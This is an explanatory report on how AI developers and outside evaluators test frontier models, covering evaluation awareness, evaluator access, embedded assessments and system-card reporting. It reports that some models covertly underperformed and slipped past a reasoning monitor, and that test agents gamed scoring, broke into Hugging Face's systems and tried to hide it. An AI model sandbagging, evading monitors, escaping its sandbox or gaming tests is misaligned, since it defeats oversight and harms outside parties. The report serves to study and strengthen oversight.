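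Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real work. When OpenAI asked another model to tell Astra's replayed work from the original, that model mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Developers can also set aside the runs in which a model said it suspected a test. When OpenAI did this, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain why Astra did better, though suspicion it did not voice still might.

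Researchers can also suppress the internal patterns that seem to represent "this is a test" and see whether the model behaves differently. When this was done to Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, but the model remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. *Claude Opus 4.6* reports modest increases in that model's misbehaviour, mainly in helping with misuse. These results suggest that recognising a test improves a model's scores somewhat but doesn't account for all of its good behaviour. The effect of recognition could be larger than these results show, because Anthropic found that the technique mostly stopped Opus 4.6 from voicing its suspicion and had less effect on silent recognition.

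### Deliberate failure

A model that recognises a capability test could fail it on purpose. As with tests of conduct, this undermines reassuring results but not alarming ones, because a model can't produce a working attack without having the skill to do so.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform without being noticed. It told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do so on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models' scores fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop that large would have taken Astra's raw score on errors in unpublished laboratory methods from well above the expert baseline to below it. OpenAI then told the models to hide what they were doing and had a monitor read their reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught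 almost none from either model.

OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company would probably be "unable to catch it reliably". This finding is about Astra's ability to avoid detection. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and mentioned the monitor, but did not ask it to hide anything, the model did not try to conceal anything on these questions.

Anthropic checked whether its models underperformed on tests without being told to. It drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6, including runs by two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate errors and low-effort work, and a researcher checked the suspicious ones. They found no explicit cases. Assuming the grader would have caught every case, the true rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.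 But the grader could judge only what the model wrote, and Anthropic conceded that it could easily have missed subtle, unspoken underperformance.

Mowshowitz suggests a different check, comparing a model's dangerous skills with related harmless ones. The two tend to go together, so a model that does badly at weapons biology but well at closely related medical work should arouse suspicion. Comparing different testers' results can serve a similar purpose. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Deliberate failure could explain the difference, but so could weaker elicitation or easier questions, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

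### The case for imperfect tests

These faults matter much more when models' scores are close than when they are far apart. Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, and no plausible scoring error would reverse their order. A success also sets a lower bound on a model's ability, which better tools or more cooperation from the model can only raise. Leaked answers can make that bound unreliable on a question set, but a working attack on a newly disclosed flaw is hard to fake. A developer has good reason to tighten its safeguards after such a result, even if its other tests are poor.

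A lower bound on a model's capability doesn't support the claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous, which a developer needs to justify releasing it without strong safeguards. Developers can rely less on that claim by assuming the model has the dangerous ability and testing their safeguards accordingly. Underestimating capability then does less damage, but the developer depends more on conduct and safeguard tests, and evaluation awareness affects conduct tests most.

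METR is somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were so visible. OpenAI caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and told METR about it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. By the same reasoning, METR would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned in training to avoid detection. A developer therefore can't assume that a cleaner record means a better-behaved model, even though successful safety training should also produce a cleaner record.

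### The break-in at Hugging Face

Testing can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that they also tried to hide what they had done. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

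METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which breached another company's security. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The incident centred on very hard problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges. Like Sol in METR's time-horizon tasks, but on a larger scale, the agents targeted the scoring when the problems were too hard. Sol's behaviour left the testers without a reliable number.

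The test was more dangerous because it was set up to elicit the model's best performance. To do that, testers switch off a model's safeguards, give it powerful tools and let it keep trying. If the test environment has a gap, the model is then well equipped to attack systems outside it. Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, in which its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, so the problem is not limited to one company.

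OpenAI responded by tightening isolation and monitoring and encrypting its Astra checkpoints. It also looked for signs that other models might repeat the behaviour. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at similar problems, 43% contained speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% of Astra's.

### Why release is a late checkpoint

The break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing, so no decision about release could have prevented it. A test of the final model comes after months of training, and often after staff have begun to use the model in their work. By then someone could have stolen its weights, or the model could have escaped from a training environment, as one model did on 20 September, or put flaws into the code the company will use to build its successor. A release test protects customers and the people they might attack, but does nothing about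 harm that has already happened inside the company.

OpenAI now requires its Astra models to pass an alignment test before staff can use them, followed by a period of restricted use. When developers test a half-trained model, however, it may fail for reasons that later training would have fixed, or pass and then gain a dangerous ability the following week. They therefore have to repeat the tests, which slows the work. They also still need to test before release, because that is when the model becomes available to millions of strangers.

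Earlier tests also don't show whether repeated training teaches models to evade monitoring, as METR worries it might. Finding out would require following the training to see which faults disappeared and why. METR considers this impossible in an ordinary test before release because it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

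## How outsiders check a developer's tests

Few outsiders get the access METR would need to follow a model's training. Most run their own tests on a copy of the model, or judge whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions. In 2026 a few also worked inside the companies, with access to some internal systems and staff.

These methods catch different errors. An outsider running its own tests may find an ability that the developer failed to draw out, but it can't tell whether the developer monitors all its internal use of the model. A reviewer can notice that a confident claim depends on a saturated test, but usually has to trust that the developer has shared all the relevant results. An outsider working inside the company can look for missing results, if the developer allows it.

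Outside testing is the most established of the three. OpenAI has given outside teams early checkpoints since GPT-4. It describes the work as open-ended because each team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about a particular ability. For GPT-5, the subjects included hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and acting alone for long periods. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that testers of its o3 model had received launch candidates as well as early checkpoints.

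### What each level of access can show

Outside testers' access to a model limits what their tests can show. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels that combine access to the model with information about it, each including everything in the level before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer explains | What the evaluator can conclude |
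|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers and chain of thought, with filters on or off, on several checkpoints and a helpful-only version | The system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the topics it left out of training, its safeguards, and in brief what its own tests found | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model, see how likely it was to choose each word, and see how the filters responded | How it ran its own tests, and the settings of the released product | A firmer estimate of the model's full ability, and of how its safeguards hold up under attack |
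| White-box | Read and change the model's internal activity, train it towards any goal, and inspect the filters directly | Full test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Whether the model has hidden abilities or behaviour, and whether the developer's reported results are right |

Even black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, gives an evaluator far more than a customer gets. But the evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so the result depends on which ones it thinks to try.

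Grey-box access can replace a lot of trial and error. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise refuses. An evaluator who can only read the answers has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals in 100 attempts (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token, so an evaluator who has them can see the one-in-1,000 chance in a single attempt. The evaluator would still have to find out whether the rest of the answer would help an attacker.

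This level also includes fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals. ARC did not have access to fine-tuning when it tested GPT-4 in 2023.

White-box access matters most when a model might be hiding something. Researchers needed it, for example, to suppress the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seem to represent "this is a test". An outsider who sees only a model's answers can't repeat that experiment and has to trust the developer's result. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer hasn't released.

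One kind of access can't always replace another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find from the model's answers alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data. Internal transcripts, by contrast, can show whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a badly run test.

Developers have reasons to limit what they share with outside evaluators. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct part of the model. A list of working attacks on the filters would be valuable to criminals. Evaluators who work for several companies could also carry one company's methods to another without meaning to.

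Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, logging what evaluators do, and inviting them on site for the most sensitive work. They conclude that grey-box access is already feasible. They would reserve black-box tests for minor updates or low-risk models, and suggest white-box access when the release decision depends on the result. They relied on public documents to describe current practice, so some private arrangements may give evaluators more access than they report.

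### How long outsiders get

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of serious risks. Evaluators have usually had less time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but the entries quote the relevant system card or evaluator's report. The table gives a selection, with the final row from OpenAI's tests of Astra.

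| Model and release date | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
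| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

For o3, the shorter figure comes from OpenAI's system card and the longer one from METR. They agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

GPT-5 came closest to the European standard. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The four weeks between first access and release contain 20 working days, but METR spent only three weeks on the evaluation. OpenAI then had six days to act on the results before launch.

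The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the period in the code. Apollo received one checkpoint of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model on 5 February. Declining to assess the model was more useful to readers than a hurried all-clear would have been, but it left Anthropic to decide on the release without Apollo's view.

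The outside testing periods did not get steadily longer after GPT-5. miclchen warns that these periods may not be typical, because many developers never say how long an outside test lasted. Some of the figures also overstate the testing time, since an evaluator who gets access seven days before launch may not have seven days to work.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and try well-known attacks but can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. But longer access can delay a release and takes up company staff's time. The model may also change during a 20-day evaluation. Developers could avoid part of the delay by letting evaluators prepare their tests on earlier checkpoints.

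### Testing by governments

The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release for their governments. Neither sells anything to the developers, but the developers still decide what the two bodies can see. By May 2026 five US developers had testing agreements with CAISI. Access is also voluntary under the 2026 executive order, in which the government asks for up to 30 days with certain models. Thirty days usually include 21 or 22 working days, so a test that used the full period would meet the European standard.

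In practice CAISI has had less time. It had one week each for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the week for Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red teaming.

Both institutes have sometimes had deeper access than other outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown the institutes how their safeguards work, including known vulnerabilities and the scores that filters gave to particular requests, and have let them test several versions of some filters. With that information, an evaluator can find and target the weakest part of a defence sooner.

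AISI publishes many of its own results, including those on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and in December 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on OpenAI's o1. But much of what the public knows about government tests comes from the developers' system cards. For example, Anthropic's cards are the source for both of CAISI's one-week testing windows. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes outside findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", so the company decides what is relevant.

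The institutes have good reason to keep some findings private, because a detailed account of how they got past a filter would help others do the same. Those findings mainly need to reach the developer, which can repair the filter. The public can't tell from a short summary in a system card whether the developer has repaired it.

### Reviewing the developer's own evidence

A reviewer starts from the developer's argument. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 assesses the danger that the model might undermine the company's work. METR (2026) published a review of that report in March. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, so METR could judge evidence that the public could not see.

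Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR reviewed that too. It published both reviews, with an appendix on how it had worked and how the two differed. METR also said it would publish another review if the final public report contained changes that affected its opinion. Without that condition, a company could get a favourable review of one text and publish another. In May, METR (2026) did the same when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research.

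Reviewers using this method examine the reasoning as well as the results, so they can detect a conclusion that goes further than the evidence. The method also takes much less computing than running new tests. But reviewers work mainly with what the company chose to collect. If the company never ran an important test, they can point out that it's missing but can't supply the results.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combines review with testing. Four developers gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information. METR also used its own tests, public documents and the findings of a team that had worked inside a company. METR examined whether AI agents in use within the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. It designed the assessment to be repeatable at intervals and to cover whole companies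 rather than single models, so a company could not avoid scrutiny of a model by keeping it unreleased.

### Working inside the company

A test just before release comes late and covers only the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider with perfect access to a model would still not know whether the company's monitors cover all its agents, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. To find that out, an evaluator has to see internal systems and talk to the people who run them, which researchers call embedded evaluation.

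An early trial ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, starting the day after OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

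OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness the evaluators found in the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this by the time they published in October.

The separate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows that outside researchers need time as well as access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers had two days on site at first, and six in total after later visits. They had so much material to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

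Anthropic has since given METR much broader access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, as of 15 October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR can publish without approval, and it can explain what kind of information Anthropic has removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

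METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. A published result from the lowest tier is weaker evidence than the same result from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic refused permission to publish others.

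OpenAI began its own programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a further assessment of the monitors.
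- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's tests of model conduct detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training runs.

METR's assessment comes closest of the four to what is needed to find out whether training removes faults or hides them. METR can take samples from checkpoints during the training run and compare them with what the monitors recorded. It chooses what to investigate within the access OpenAI has agreed to.

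The publication terms vary between arrangements.

| Arrangement | Systems and staff within reach | What the developer may remove | Whether evaluators may say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can reach, with staff encouraged to share information | Customer data, legally privileged material, some details of model design and a few other narrow categories | Yes, including whether they agree |
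| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Agreed models, code, data and training results, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including how it affects their conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | A handful of models, and selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Yes, including which requests for access OpenAI refused |

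If reviewers have the right to explain a redaction, readers can judge how far to trust what remains, though they still can't see the missing evidence. For example, if Transluce writes that OpenAI refused to show it a particular test, readers know that Transluce's conclusions don't cover that test. The July pilot didn't include this right, so readers of its summary can't tell how much OpenAI removed or how important the removed material was.

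Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that it may disclose any refusal to confirm. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumour and honest mistakes, but it also means that an employee's confidential report of a problem may not be enough for Apollo to publish the claim.

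The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious, because much of the case for embedded evaluation concerns the months before release. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on released ones. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can act on them, but the public won't learn from Transluce's report about a danger in an unreleased model.

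### Who pays, and who chooses the evaluators

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a place to work. It also approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly.

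Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess or depend on it financially. A rule against payment removes an obvious reason to please the developer, but an evaluator still needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station inspectors permanently in large banks. Those inspectors have legal authority to be there, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

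Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like a contract with OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps correct a training run is poorly placed to judge the result independently.

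### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the evaluators have very narrow access. She said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

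Von Arx's point about Slack and free conversation concerns what evaluators can find out, as well as their status. Evaluators can request a document only if they know it exists. Colleagues mention problems to each other that nobody has written up, and evaluators who can speak only to approved people about agreed subjects are less likely to hear of them.

The critics include Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety employees, and all three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent inquiry would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the inquiry covers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI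 for copyright infringement, but the terms the magazine criticises appear in the announcements themselves.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can seek official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. AI companies also worry that embedded staff could take their secrets to a rival, which gives OpenAI a practical reason for caution.

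The critics are right about the promise itself. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. Anthropic's agreement with METR also weakens the argument that the need for secrecy rules out broader access. But that agreement was only weeks old when OpenAI announced its terms, too recent to show whether such access leads to leaks.

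The assessments still have some value despite the broken promise. Apollo and METR will see training records that outsiders testing through an API don't get, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators for worthwhile investigations, but he insists that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase. Transluce expects to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but it and OpenAI have not yet settled the details.

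## What developers publish and what they leave out

Few people can read an evaluator's full findings or a company's internal test logs. Everyone else has to judge a model from the documents its developer chooses to publish. These documents vary in quality and cover different subjects, so a fact missing from one may appear in another.

### Cards, frameworks and risk reports

A system card covers one model, or a few related ones, and reports the tests and safeguards behind a particular release. A safety framework defines terms that cards use, such as "High" and "Critical", but contains no results. A risk report starts from a danger, such as sabotage by a model working inside the company, and uses evidence to assess how serious it is. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 is an example. A risk report must state and justify how much danger remains, whereas a card can list dozens of test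 scores without doing so.

Google divides the material differently, with a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety and security report. The card describes the training data, intended uses, limitations and benchmark scores, and summarises the safety results. In the card, Google states that the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but not what those thresholds were. The longer report covers Google's safeguards, its tests against each threshold, and three assessments Google had not made before: how far AI has automated research within Google DeepMind, how likely people are to lose control of its models, and how Argon tends to behave. Google said it had expanded its reporting because AI abilities were advancing quickly and the risks called for greater accountability to the public.

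In thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Google's long report on Argon but found it frustrating to use. He had no way to tell what many of the scores meant, and Google described its safeguards only vaguely, citing trade secrets. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some tests and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He found this clearest in the tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. When the comparison model changes from test to test, readers can't tell whether anything got worse.

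OpenAI publishes a full system card and an announcement written for customers, and sometimes a shorter safety summary. The summaries are easier to read, but the company chooses what to highlight. For example, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 system card with the six things it considered most important to know.

The announcements are even more selective. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because the test's organisers had excluded nine in which a fallback model replaced Fable. On a broader index by the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable led with 65 points to Astra's 62, according to Mynavi News'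 *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Both results can be accurate. They concern usefulness rather than danger, but companies are just as free to choose which comparisons to feature when they report safety results.

A card can also change after publication. OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes to the GPT-6 Astra card. The company corrected the health scores, removed a chart it thought confusing, updated some of its alignment tests and added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It also added excerpts from Astra's reasoning to show what it had counted as an attempt to game oversight. The log is good practice because it lets readers tell whether a critic misread the card or read an earlier version. Small edits can matter too. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI changed the wording of the self-improvement section of the GPT-6.2 card on launch day.

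Outside these three companies, safety reporting has been less detailed. Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 described how the company had tested the model's ability to help with cyberattacks and stated that it posed no catastrophic risk, but gave no scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model for anyone to use. Its technical report on R1, published in January 2025, explained in detail how the company had trained the model but reported no tests of whether it could help with biological weapons or hacking.

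### The STREAM standard

Readers may need more than a score to interpret a test result. The STREAM standard, written by McCaslin and colleagues, specifies what else a developer should report. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups. The first version covers question sets in chemistry and biology, though they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to hacking and AI research.

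| Group | What the developer should report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The harm and ability the test relates to, the results that would establish or rule out that ability, and a sample question with an answer | To see whether the test measures anything an attacker needs |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the developer wrote and checked the marking rules, and how far different graders agreed | To judge how hard the test is and how much chance or poor marking could affect the score |
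| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on, and the prompting and tools | To tell a weak model from a weak attempt or an active filter |
| Performance | Average and best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions | To see whether a difference between models is real |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were, how the developer recruited and motivated them, and how they scored, or a reason for using some other comparison | To turn a percentage into a level of skill |
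| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have proved it wrong, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for analysis, and any disagreements | To check that the conclusion follows, and that the company did not choose its standard after seeing the score |

STREAM grades only how well a developer reports a test, so a useless test could get full marks if it were documented perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues chose this limit because outsiders can't assess the quality of a test until the company has described it.

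Much of what STREAM requires can be reported briefly. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio states in three sentences that it tested two pre-release checkpoints between 2 and 9 April 2026 with the developer's biological content filter switched off. Readers can therefore tell that the filter did not lower the scores and that the testers had about a week.

Developers still leave out basic details. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test of hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. The missing details include the number of questions, which determines how much chance can affect the score. On a test with 33 questions, for example, a score of about 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 66%, so two models whose scores differ by 15 points could easily be equally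 good.

### How three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available that spring. For most tests, two researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

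No report did well. Anthropic's best result for any single test was 11 of the 23 applicable criteria at least partially satisfied, and Google's was 5 of 19. OpenAI's results varied by test, with 11 of 20 for a set of questions on laboratory methods but 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. These counts are generous because partially satisfied criteria count in full.

The three reports had different strengths. On a test of virology troubleshooting, Google was the only company to give labelled confidence intervals but also the only one to omit the experts' scores. Reed and colleagues took the best treatment of each criterion from the three reports and found that 16 of the 23 criteria were satisfied at least in part, including eight in full. Companies could therefore improve their reports a good deal just by copying one another.

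Google left out expert scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model did better than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

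The format of that virology test also hid an improvement in OpenAI's o3. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later gave both models its recommended version, which requires them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably could no longer separate the two models. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI concealed nothing, but a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

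None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Anthropic, for example, reported a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them. A reader couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a course of action, and an ability to plan would be much more worrying.

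Companies have reasons to keep test questions private, since published ones can end up in the training data of later models and some contain dangerous information. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one example, redacted if necessary, would show what the test is like while keeping the rest secret. The need to protect questions is a weaker excuse for not saying in advance which score would change the company's mind.

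The study covers only three reports, all written before STREAM existed, so it can't show whether the standard has changed anything. Some later reporting is clearly better by STREAM's criteria. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published the number of questions in its biology sets, the experts' scores, results with refusals counted in different ways, and provisional pass marks for the tests of Critical ability. The same card contains the sparse account of the hallucination test, so a report can meet the standard for one test and fall far short of it for another.

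### Reading one result in the GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI reported that in one hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts at recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and V8, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. STREAM's criteria were written for biology, but they work well enough as a guide to interpreting this result.

The test is fairly clearly relevant, because criminals exploit flaws after they are disclosed, while many people have yet to install the fixes. But it covers only part of the skill described by OpenAI's Critical threshold, because it used known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown flaws or novel attacks.

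The strength of the evidence that the new model improved on the old one depends on how many attempts each model made. With 200 independent attempts each, the 95% intervals would be about 47% to 60% for the new model and 25% to 38% for the old, and there would be little doubt about the improvement. With 40 attempts each, the intervals would be about 38% to 68% and 19% to 47%, which overlap. The improvement is even harder to confirm if many of the attempts involved the same few flaws.

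An ordinary customer can't check the figure by repeating the test, because the released model refuses much of this work. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's plan to reduce cyber refusals at launch only for a small, separately approved group. Readers have to trust OpenAI on how it ran the attempts and what it counted as a success, or look to evaluators with special access. OpenAI had two such groups test the model. The UK's AI Security Institute placed it among the best models at hacking, but Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Irregular used different challenges, which may explain why it didn't find the gain OpenAI did.

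OpenAI's Critical rating of the model doesn't follow from the 53.5%, because the company's framework sets no threshold score for that rating. The rating makes more sense as a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already rated Critical and which did worse on this test. That is a sound reason for keeping the strictest safeguards, but the new score doesn't show whether OpenAI's rating of the earlier model was right.

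For biology, the evidence in the card is more mixed, and OpenAI published the disagreement. On OpenAI's own tests, the model's scores fell slightly at the High level and rose slightly overall at the Critical level. The card reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Reporting such conflicts is one of STREAM's criteria for interpretation. OpenAI also said it had begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical in biology and was developing four scenarios to help it do so, which partly meets the standard's call for predictions.

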